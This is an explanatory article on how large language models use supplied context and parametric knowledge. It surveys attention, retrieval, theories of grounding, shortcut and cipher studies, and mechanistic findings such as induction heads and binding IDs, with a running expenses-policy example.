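# Limitations of large language models in grounding and context-sensitive reasoning

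## Grounding, context and how a language model uses them

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs, and people often give them material to work with, such as a contract, an email thread or search results. An answer can then draw on that material or on what the model learned in training. Usually the two agree. When they disagree, or when the material has a gap or changes partway through a conversation, the model may give a fluent answer that would be right for a different document but is wrong for the one it was given.

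### Tokens, weights and the context window

Models take in and produce tokens, fragments of text that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI estimates that a token of English text is about four characters long and that 100 tokens make about 75 words. Inside the model, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. During training, as Coelho Mollo and Millière describe in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares this prediction with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that govern its computation) to make that token more probable in that context.

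Applied to hundreds of billions of words, this procedure stores many facts in the weights, such as capital cities, drug doses and the usual terms of an expenses policy. These facts are the model's parametric knowledge, "parameter" being another name for a weight. Parametric knowledge has a cutoff date. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* lists April 30, 2026 for that model, one of the company's strongest.

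Information that is newer than the training data, or too private to be in it, has to reach the model through the context, which is everything the model receives for the present answer: instructions, documents, earlier turns, images, and the results of tools such as web search. The context window is the most text a model can take in at once. For GPT-6 Astra it is 1,050,000 tokens. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists one million tokens for the company's recent models, or very roughly 750,000 words, and counts the model's own output against that total. According to the page, accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows, an effect known as context rot. A document inside the window is available to the model but does not necessarily determine the answer.

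### Attention

Attention lets a language model weight earlier positions in the text when it computes the next token, so a sentence on page 40 of a document can affect a word of the answer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) built the Transformer around attention in *Attention Is All You Need*, and nearly all LLMs descend from that design.

From the vector at each position, the model computes three new vectors by multiplying with learned matrices: a query, a key and a value. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may draw on. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) It divides each product by the square root of $d_k$, the length of the key vectors, which keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights, and the weighted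 sum of the values is the output. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Softmax makes every weight positive and makes them all add up to one. For scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the weight on position $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If a hundred more positions are added that each score 0, the top position's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.07, although its score hasn't changed. If its score had been 10, its weight would have stayed above 0.99. So the right passage can keep most of the weight when text is added, provided that training has taught the model to score that passage far above the rest.

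The original Transformer stacked several attention layers. Each layer ran eight of these operations, called heads, in parallel, and each head had its own matrices. In the part that generates text, a mask blocks attention to later positions. After the last layer, another softmax gives a probability for every possible next token. The system picks one of these tokens, adds it to the context and repeats the process.

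The formula has no term for authority. The company's policy, last year's version of it and a joke in the same email thread all enter as vectors, and the matrices that score them are weights learned in training. Parametric knowledge therefore shapes how the model processes the documents, as well as how it answers questions that the documents leave open.

### Retrieval and written-out reasoning

A company may hold more documents than any window can take. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) handles this by searching for relevant documents and giving them to the model along with the question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the method under that name. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever turned the question and each passage into vectors and picked the passages with the largest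 dot products, and a generator wrote an answer from the question and the passages. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a weighted sum over the top $k$ passages $z$:

$$p(y\mid x)\approx\sum_{z\,\in\,\text{top-}k} p(z\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,z)$$

Here $p(z\mid x)$ reflects how well a passage matches the question, and $p(y\mid x,z)$ is the probability that the generator gives the answer when it has that passage.

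Lewis and colleagues tested their retrieval-augmented system by changing the edition of Wikipedia it could search. They listed 82 world leaders whose posts had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" with each edition. The system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 edition, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 edition. When edition and year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The model's weights were the same throughout, so most of the answers must have depended on the documents. However, the questions were short and factual, and the generator had only 400 million parameters, very few by current standards.

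The same system also used information stored in its weights. On one set of questions, it correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. When it generated a sentence about Hemingway's novels, one passage strongly influenced the first word of a title, but that influence then levelled off because the generator could complete "The Sun Also Rises" from its weights. This kind of completion is useful for the titles of novels, but when the question is about a company's expenses policy, it could produce a rule that the company never made.

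RAG is now an ordinary product feature. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes how projects load only relevant content into the window, and how earlier messages are automatically summarized once a conversation nears the limit. Software therefore often determines what the context contains, and it can introduce errors before the model generates any tokens.

Reasoning models are trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which adds those steps to the context. The practice grew out of chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks for the steps. Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, report that such prompting often improves results in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Later tokens can draw on the steps through attention, as they can on any other tokens, so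 a model can copy out a clause and compare two dates before giving a figure. GPT-6 Astra has five settings for how much of this reasoning it does. Anand and colleagues caution that the written steps may be a rationalisation after the fact, which limits what they can reveal about an error.

### Three senses of "grounding"

Coelho Mollo and Millière rightly complain that people mix up the different meanings of "grounding" in the research literature. They count five, three of which are relevant here.

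The oldest dispute is about how words connect to the world. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the psychologist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could mean anything except to the people who interpret them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary alone, where every definition leads only to more symbols. He proposed tying elementary symbols to the senses, for example by connecting the word "horse" to detectors for the visual features that distinguish horses from other animals.

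A model trained only on text resembles the dictionary learner, and Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, held that ChatGPT still lacked direct sensorimotor grounding. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more hopeful, arguing that some models, particularly those further trained on human feedback, have the kind of causal and historical relation to the world that gives words their reference, and that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) disagrees, arguing that LLMs circumvent the grounding problem without solving it because any grounding in their output comes from humans. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence from inside the models, reporting attention heads in the middle layers that gather information about the environment and use it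 to predict the matching words. A follower of Harnad could accept this finding and still deny that the model's word "horse" refers to any real horse.

In research on conversation, "grounding" also refers to something people do together. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines it as the joint process of reaching a mutual belief that everyone has understood well enough for current purposes. What the partners establish this way becomes their common ground. In one recorded exchange the paper discusses, a man called Alan asks a woman called Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks, "have a car?", and answers no only after he confirms. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until she had checked it and he had confirmed.

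Language models often fail to check what a user means, or at least did in 2023, when *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) noted that dialogue systems usually guessed instead. An employee who asks about "the trip" may have two trips in mind, and an assistant that guesses can apply the right policy to the wrong trip. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines whether what a user and an assistant with stored memory have settled survives when software compresses the conversation and retrieves it in a later session. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) stresses that both sides must establish common ground, by signalling as well as checking.

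The main subject here is grounding in supplied sources, which means basing an answer on the information supplied, so that the answer changes when that information changes. Coelho Mollo and Millière use a broader term, "epistemic grounding", for any link between language and a store of information. Their example is MYCIN, an early program that searched a base of medical rules to suggest diagnoses of blood infections. Grounding in supplied sources is a stricter standard because it requires the answer to change with the source. Neither a citation nor a correct answer is enough to meet it, since a model can name the correct page and still answer from its weights, which may also contain the correct answer. Testing for this kind of grounding requires altering the source and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, as Lewis and colleagues did with two editions of Wikipedia.

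Grounding in one of these senses doesn't guarantee grounding in another. A person whose words are well connected to the world can misread an expenses policy, and a simple program with no perception can look up the right line in it. The older senses still come up in arguments about why models fail, and a failure to establish common ground can look exactly like a failure to read. In *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of reasoning errors, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) note that some researchers trace such errors to learning passively from text, without the experience of acting in a physical and social world.

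### An example: the travel policy

Grounding supplies the right information. Context-sensitive reasoning draws the conclusion that holds in the current situation, when a different situation would call for a different conclusion. An office example shows how both can go wrong.

An employee of a French company spent €40 on dinner during an overnight trip in March. She asks the company's assistant how much she can claim. The assistant's context contains the travel policy, which refunds the actual cost of dinner up to €50 with a receipt. The right answer is €40, with a receipt. This easy case reveals little about whether the model used the policy, because many companies have a similar rule and a model could give the same answer without the document.

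Suppose instead that the policy contradicts common practice: the company pays a flat €50 for every dinner on an overnight trip, whatever the employee spent, and requires no receipts. She can now claim €50 without a receipt. An answer of "€40, with a receipt" would follow the general custom instead of the supplied policy. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict because the text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge. Song and colleagues describe how models often stick to previously learned patterns even when the context shifts, which would produce this error.

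The policy might instead cover flights and hotels but not meals, in which case no figure is right. The assistant should then abstain, which here means telling her that the policy does not settle the question and that she should ask the finance department. A plausible answer of €50 would be worse than no answer, because she might rely on it.

In another version, the original policy appears at the start of the conversation, and a later message lowers the dinner limit to €35 for trips that begin on or after March 1. Her claim is now €35. An answer of €40 would use the old limit, an error known as stale binding. But if she had travelled in February, €40 would still be correct, so always using the newest number is not a safe rule either.

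The policy may also sit in a folder with near-duplicates: one for the German subsidiary with a €30 limit, one for contractors with a €25 limit, and a draft that nobody adopted. She is on the French payroll, so the answer remains €40 with a receipt. The other files are distractors that are hard to tell apart from the right document because they share almost all its vocabulary.

Finally, the policy might set the limit at €30 for grades one to three and €50 for higher grades, while only her employment contract states that she is in grade three. She can claim €30. This is a multi-hop question because the assistant has to find her grade in the contract and then apply the policy's limit for that grade.

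Researchers have built families of tests around each of these changes. If a model handles the original policy but fails on an altered one, it has what Song and colleagues call a robustness issue. Its performance seems adequate until a small variation exposes the weakness. A new employee with the documents could probably handle every version in ten minutes. Why do language models that can now prove theorems mathematicians had left open for decades still give the wrong figure for a dinner when the right one is in the text they have just received?

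## The view that models rely on shallow patterns

Some researchers attribute these failures to shallow pattern use. In their view, the model never works out the claim and instead produces an answer from surface features that accompanied such answers in training. For example, a model asked about dinner expenses might answer "€40, with a receipt" regardless of the actual policy. Song and colleagues report that several studies trace such failures to the training objective, because predicting the next token rewards completing statistical patterns more than it rewards deliberate reasoning.

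### The octopus on the telegraph cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make the philosophical case in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020; NLU stands for natural language understanding). They define form as the observable side of language, which includes marks on a page, speech sounds and bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language. They treat meaning as a set of pairs $(e,i)$, where $e$ is an expression and $i$ is the communicative intent behind it, and define understanding as recovering $i$ from $e$. A model trained only on text gets a vast number of expressions but none of the intents, so they argue that it "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

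In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see either island, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict how B will reply to almost anything A sends. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

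The octopus handles small talk well, because A's messages resemble earlier ones. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how B got on. The octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but B often said "Cool idea, great job!" after similar messages, so it sends that. A finds the reply sensible, but Bender and Koller argue that A supplies all of its meaning. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Helping her requires knowing what bears and sticks are like, and B's past replies don't contain that information.

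The catapult is the most convincing part of the story, because people also tend to assume that a system understands their company's policy when it gives them a fluent answer about it. The bear example is harder for Bender and Koller to defend now than it was in 2020, because any current chatbot gives usable advice about bears. They could reply that the internet is full of such advice and the telegraph cable was not, but then the story no longer includes a question that a text-trained system must get wrong. Current assistants are also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers, so an argument about form alone does not strictly apply to them.

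### Shortcuts

Experimental evidence for this view predates chatbots. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse on X-rays from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others. A test set drawn from the same hospitals would not have exposed this.

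McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found the same thing in language using HANS, a test they introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019). The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the usual training data, a second sentence made up entirely of words from the first nearly always follows, so a model can score well just by checking for shared words. HANS includes pairs for which this rule fails. "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but the second doesn't follow from the first. BERT, a leading language model of the time, did well on ordinary test items but scored far below the 50% expected from guessing on the pairs that broke the rule. When the researchers added similar pairs to the training data, its accuracy on them rose sharply, so the network could learn a better rule, but its original training data had rarely required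 one.

GSM-Symbolic (2024) uses the same kind of test, changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems but not the underlying problems.

### Embers of autoregression

A researcher could count the regularities in the one dataset from which BERT learned the inference task, but chatbots learn from much of the internet, so nobody can list all their shortcuts that way. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reasons instead from the training task, next-word prediction (technically called autoregression). It argues that a system shaped by this task should show traces of it when people use the system for something else. The paper predicts that a model will be more accurate when the task is common in internet text and when the right answer is a probable piece of text, with a smaller effect from the probability of the input. It predicts these effects even for tasks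 in which probability is irrelevant.

Their main example is the shift cipher, in which each letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?". Anyone who can undo one shift can undo them all by the same method. But some shifts are far more common online than others. Internet forums use a shift of 13, known as rot-13, to hide spoilers, and writers who explain ciphers tend to choose a shift of one, or of three because Julius Caesar used it. The researchers told GPT-4 which shift applied, gave it an example and asked it to decode ordinary news sentences. It scored at least 50% on those three shifts and below 3% on the other 22. For a sentence with a shift of 12, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", but GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet".

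Other tasks gave the same pattern:

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | shift of 1 | 82% | shift of 2 | 2% |
| Forming an acronym | first letter of each word | 76% | second letter of each word | 3% |
| Sorting words | alphabetical order | 80% | reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Applying a formula | multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

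The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the rare one has no special use. Sorting numbers served as a control for sorting words. Web pages mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but they mention ascending and descending order about equally often, and GPT-4 sorted numbers about equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). GPT-4 did better with shifts of one and three than with rot-13, which fits the pattern less well because rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web text the researchers counted. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from their sample. This is plausible, but outsiders can only estimate what a model was trained on.

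The effect of probable answers needs a little mathematics. Let $x$ be the coded text and $y$ a possible decoding. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x\mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on the numerator, $P(x\mid y)P(y)$. $P(x\mid y)$ measures how well the coded text fits a candidate, and $P(y)$ measures how probable the candidate is as English text. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, $P(x\mid y)$ is zero for every decoding except the right one, so $P(y)$ makes no difference. For a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly, $P(x\mid y)$ is above zero for several candidates, so $P(y)$ helps determine which one it chooses.

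In rot-13, "bjy" stands for "owl" and "bja" for "own". Suppose a model is decoding "bjy" as the last word of "Are they now building a bridge of their ...". Based on its grasp of the cipher, the letters "bjy" are 20 times as probable if the word is "owl" as if it is "own", but "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" at the end of that sentence. The model then favours "own" by 50 to one. Those odds are invented, but GPT-4 did answer "own" when the right answer was "owl". It also turned "otters" into "others". McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave roughly as if it computed these two quantities, not that it literally does so.

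Researchers tested the effect on 100 news sentences by replacing some words with improbable ones and then shuffling the words. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?". GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences from the rot-13 cipher but only 13% of the shuffled ones. A travel policy that pays a flat €50 without a receipt is like an improbable sentence. If the model is at all uncertain about what the policy says, it tends to favor the customary rule.

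### Reasoning models

GPT-4 gave these answers without writing out any steps. A year later the same team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1-preview decoded 92% of the ciphers with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. Its worst result was close to GPT-4's best, but it was still more accurate when the answer was more probable.

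With o1, the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed. On acronyms, it scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, though it used far more tokens on the second-letter version. To check for a difference that perfect scores might obscure, the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that begin with "i". On this version, o1 did clearly better in alphabetical order than in reverse. The researchers suspect that probability affects the written steps or the choice among lines of reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made a related case against reasoning models by giving them increasingly large puzzles.

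Some of the original failures have since almost disappeared. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list more accurately when the answer was a common number such as 30 than when it was 29. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting task on which six recent models together scored 80.3% without written reasoning and 99.3% with reasoning set to high. Two Claude models made no errors in either condition. The task had only five items, too few to show whether models still do better when the answer is a common number, but near-perfect accuracy leaves little room for such an advantage.

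### The missing common ground

The cipher results concern what models get wrong and don't establish what they represent internally. In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that models lack any stable common ground with the user. Worden describes common ground as a store of facts that each speaker keeps, ordered by how prominent they are at the moment. Each message changes both speakers' stores in the same way. If A says "he will come" and Fred is the only person in sight, B takes "he" to mean Fred, and both add the fact that A expects Fred. When B replies "we will set off then", A knows which time B means because the previous message made it prominent.

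On this account, LLMs have patterns of words but no facts, so they cannot build such a store. Their output looks as if it rests on a common ground because they learned from conversations between people who shared one. But a model can switch from one common ground to another mid-sentence if the resulting words look acceptable. Worden explains hallucinations (fluent false statements) this way, since nothing in the system maintains the shared assumption that the conversation is factual. Stale binding, such as applying the travel policy's old dinner limit, would also fit this description.

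Worden also doubts that passing tests can show much. A multiplication program could be an enormous table of stored results, with no record of where they came from. If it gets 120 test problems right, the tester has checked only 120 entries in the table. People trust a pocket calculator because they know its method and can prove that it works for any two numbers. Worden holds that nobody can have a comparable theory of a network with billions of weights.

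This is a fair warning about benchmarks, but the claims about what models contain are weaker. Worden asserts that models have no facts without examining the inside of one. He also argues that they have no beliefs because only digital electronics happens inside a computer, but the same reasoning would deny beliefs to people, since only electrochemistry happens inside a skull. Worden also writes that an LLM can recite the rules of chess but can't complete a legal game, and cites no test. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024), Karvonen trained a small language model only on the written moves of chess games, and more than 99% of its own moves were legal. The model was a specialist, not an assistant, but it had learned to follow rules that depend on everything that has happened in the game so far. McCoy and colleagues also predicted which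 ciphers GPT-4 would fail on, which is at least the beginning of a theory.

### Replies about meaning

Bender and Koller's argument depends on meaning being a relation to something outside language. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that this relation is the main part of meaning. They ask the reader to imagine postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, and stamps larger than a house for mailing very large packages. All of these could be stamps, so the concept can't consist in a link to things that look a certain way. Its conceptual role defines it, meaning its relations to other concepts such as letters, payment and delivery. Text contains many such relations. On their account, once a model assigns a high probability to people putting stamps on letters so that the letters can be delivered, it has some of the meaning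 of "stamp".

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that conceptual-role theories traditionally require sensitivity to what follows from what, as well as to which words are similar, and this reply has yet to meet that requirement. The octopus had noticed that "coconut" appears in the same contexts as "mango", which is much less than knowing what follows from there being a coconut on the beach. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects the reply altogether and holds that even the word "and" means nothing when an LLM produces it.

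Other philosophers accept that reference matters but think a text-trained model can have it. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that LLMs may inherit reference from the communities whose text they learned from. If so, the octopus's "coconut" could refer to coconuts because A's and B's did, although the octopus still could not help build a catapult.

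Coelho Mollo and Millière, in the paper that separated the senses of grounding, try to explain how the connection could arise inside the model. They start from theories on which an internal state represents whatever it has the function of tracking, and gets that function from a history of selection. A heart, for example, has the function of pumping blood because hearts persisted by pumping blood. When developers fine-tune a model on human preferences, raters reward answers partly for being true. States that track the world then survive training because they track it, so on these theories they represent the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that next-token prediction alone might also produce such states in limited domains, where tracking the facts is the best way to predict the text. The argument is persuasive to the extent that raters can tell true answers from merely plausible ones.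 If they can't, training selects for plausibility, as the shallow-pattern view predicts.

Researchers disagree about this. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language researchers who responded thought that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports Pavlick's view that progress depends on studying the models' internal representations, and that thought experiments are no substitute for doing so.

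### Why probability is not the whole explanation

GPT-4's mistakes on the ciphers suggest that it did not always just recite probable text. On rot-13, its answers needed an average of 3.4 single-character insertions, deletions or replacements to match the correct text. In one answer, "independent" became "impending" and "Indonesia" became "Indianapolis", so the model must have been using the coded letters. With a shift of 10, the average was 68.4, and some answers were famous quotations, including the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. Bayes' rule predicts this difference. A model that can hardly decode the input falls back on $P(y)$, the prior probability of the output, while one that decodes it fairly well needs $P(y)$ only to settle doubtful cases.

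GPT-4 also correctly decoded 13% of the shuffled nonsense sentences, which nobody had written before. A bias towards probable text can therefore exist alongside a working but unreliable procedure. McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, but they explicitly do not claim that models can't do the harder ones.

People show similar biases. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models short everyday scenarios with two possible endings. If soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, nearly everyone says that the soup gets warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, the better answer is "colder", but both people and models often miss it. People averaged 71%, while GPT-5.2 scored 87% and DeepSeek-R1 scored 90%.

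Studdiford and Lupyan then found that some neurons in the models responded to the abstract structure of a scenario and others to its specific content. Disturbing the content neurons did more to reduce the models' resemblance to human answers. They conclude that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching, and they suggest that it is "neither shallow nor a fallback mechanism". The experiment explains why models err like people, but it reveals less about how the best models get the right answer, since those models were more accurate than the participants and resembled them less.

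### What the view predicts

The shallow-pattern view still makes definite predictions. Models should fail more often on versions of a task that are rare in the training data than on equally difficult common ones. Their wrong answers should tend towards the usual answer, so an assistant that misreads the flat-rate travel policy should say "€40, with a receipt" much more often than "€27". As models improve, failures should persist longest on rare cases.

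Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested the first prediction in *EsoLang-Bench* with programming languages that hardly anyone uses. They asked five models, including GPT-5.4, to solve 80 short problems in Python and JavaScript and then in five deliberately strange languages. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, and another, Shakespeare, makes programs look like plays. GitHub lists about 685,000 projects for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. The top models solved every problem in Python. The best score in the strange languages was 11.2%, even though the prompt included the documentation and the models could in some conditions revise their code after seeing it run.

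That result appears to support the view strongly, although the languages are hard by design as well as rare, so the effects of rarity and difficulty are mixed. A follow-up by the same group helps separate them a little. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave six coding agents a workspace where they could edit files and run programs as often as they liked. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% over four of the languages. For Brainfuck, it usually wrote a Python program that generated the Brainfuck code. When it had to write Brainfuck directly, its score fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29. This could still fit the shallow-pattern view, since the agent succeeded by turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. But it did so without being told to, and the code it generated still had to follow Brainfuck's rules.

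The scores also don't follow how common each language is in public code. Brainfuck is by far the most common of the four, but five of the six agents had their lowest score, or tied for it, in Brainfuck. All six had their highest score, or tied for it, in Whitespace, which has only 125 projects on GitHub. Sharma and colleagues attribute the trouble with Brainfuck to its long programs, in which the programmer has to remember what every memory cell holds and a small edit can change all of those values.

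## The view that models track context but use it unreliably

Some researchers think that language models have real mechanisms for tracking what the context says, but that these mechanisms compete with one another and with parametric knowledge, and the wrong one sometimes determines the output. For example, an assistant that answers "€40, with a receipt" may have encoded the flat rate of €50 in its internal activity, while the customary rule had more influence on its answer. This would be a selection failure, an error in which the model contains the right information, but that information does not determine the answer.

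A selection failure produces the same wrong figure as never encoding the flat rate, so the answer alone can't show which one the assistant made. Researchers therefore change something inside the network while it runs and watch the output. In an ablation, they switch a component off, usually by setting its output to zero. In patching, they copy internal activity from a run on one text into a run on another. If the answer changes as predicted, the component or activity helped to produce it.

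### Induction heads

The simplest of these mechanisms copies earlier text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads, called induction heads, that complete repeated patterns. If token B followed token A earlier and A has just appeared again, an induction head makes B more probable. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it favours "sat". In small models, this takes two heads in different layers. The first adds information about the preceding token to each position. The second, the induction head, uses that information to find the position after the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of the token there. The procedure works even on random tokens, so it can't be a stored table of common phrases.

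Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. Induction heads formed early, during the same short period when the models got much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When a change to the architecture altered the timing of the heads' formation, the timing of the improvement changed too. In small models, ablating the heads removed much of the benefit of earlier text, but for large models the evidence was only correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the ablations to somewhat larger models, using artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters predicted at chance level, whereas ablating the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little effect. A model with 3 billion parameters got much worse but stayed above chance, so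 it must have had some other way to use the earlier text.

### Binding facts to the right person

When a document lists several employees and several limits, the model has to keep track of which limit belongs to whom as well as copy the right one. Researchers call this binding. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. If the model is asked for Bob's city, it can get the name of Thailand's capital, Bangkok, from its weights, but it needs the context to connect Bob with Thailand.

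They propose that the model marks each person and the matching country with a shared internal tag, a binding ID, by adding one vector to another. For a person $e$ and a country $a$ in pair number $k$, the internal representations are

$$\Gamma_E(e,k)=f_E(e)+b_E(k),\qquad \Gamma_A(a,k)=f_A(a)+b_A(k)$$

The $f$ terms encode the person or the country, and the $b$ terms encode the tag. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

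If this is right, exchanging the two countries' tags should make the model place Alice in Thailand. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, which had answered 99% of questions about the first person correctly and all of those about the second. After the exchange, it gave the original answers 0% and 3% of the time. Exchanging the people's tags had nearly the same effect. When they exchanged both sets, accuracy returned to 97% and 99%, because each person's tag matched the original country again. Adding random vectors instead barely changed the answers. The two disruptive edits cancelled out, as the theory had predicted, which would be hard to explain if the model were only matching words. However, the test involved only two person-country pairs, and Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task on which a model used a different mechanism.

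Longer lists are harder. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models on lists of up to 20 groups and found three ways of looking up an answer. Suppose one text lists what four people love (Ann ale, Joe jam, Pete pie, Tim tea) and asks about Tim. Another text gives Joe ale, Ann pie, Pete jam and Tim tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers patched the activity at the last token of Ann's question into the run on Tim's. The resulting answer depends on what that activity carries:

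| Mechanism | What the patched activity carries | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "second in the list" | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to "pie" | pie |

Near the beginning and end of a list, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone. In the middle of a 20-group list it accounted for only about 20% of the answers in one model, and many of the others came from neighbouring groups. The lexical and reflexive signals were sharper and often corrected the result. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three in a formula for the score of the answer in group $i$:

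$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\right)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The positional term is a bell curve centred on group $i_P$, and the curve is wider when that group is in the middle of the list. The other two terms each add a single spike, at groups $i_L$ and $i_R$. The weights $w$ come from fitting the formula to the model's behaviour. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the formula's predictions scored 0.95 against the output probabilities of a small Gemma model. Predictions from position alone scored 0.44, worse than assigning every group the same probability.

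This makes the idea of competing mechanisms precise. Several signals add to the scores, and the group with the highest total is the most probable answer. It also predicts that an assistant with a blurred positional signal might give the employee the limit from the next row of a table, whereas the shallow-pattern view predicts the customary limit.

### Context heads and memory heads

Competition is easiest to see when a text contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome" and then asked for the capital. In the later layers, they found some attention heads that promoted Paris, which they call memory heads, and others that promoted Rome, which they call context heads.

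To measure one head's contribution, the researchers ran the model on the false statement and again with a placeholder in place of "Rome". They then patched only that head's activity from the placeholder run into the original one and recorded how the probabilities of Rome and Paris changed. Without retraining any weights, they ablated the heads that most favoured the unwanted source. Across eight models, none larger than 13 billion parameters, this raised average use of the context from 50.3% to 88.8% when memory was the unwanted source, and average use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7% when the context was. Heads identified with questions about capitals also affected answers about official languages and continents.

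A result for LLaMA2-7B, a 2023 model, is especially relevant to an assistant reading a policy. When the researchers rewrote the false statements as longer documents, the model followed them only 4.0% of the time. Instructing it to rely on the document didn't help (2.2%), but ablating attention heads raised this to 73.4%. The false capital could only have come from the document, so the model must usually have had access to the false capital even when it gave the real one.

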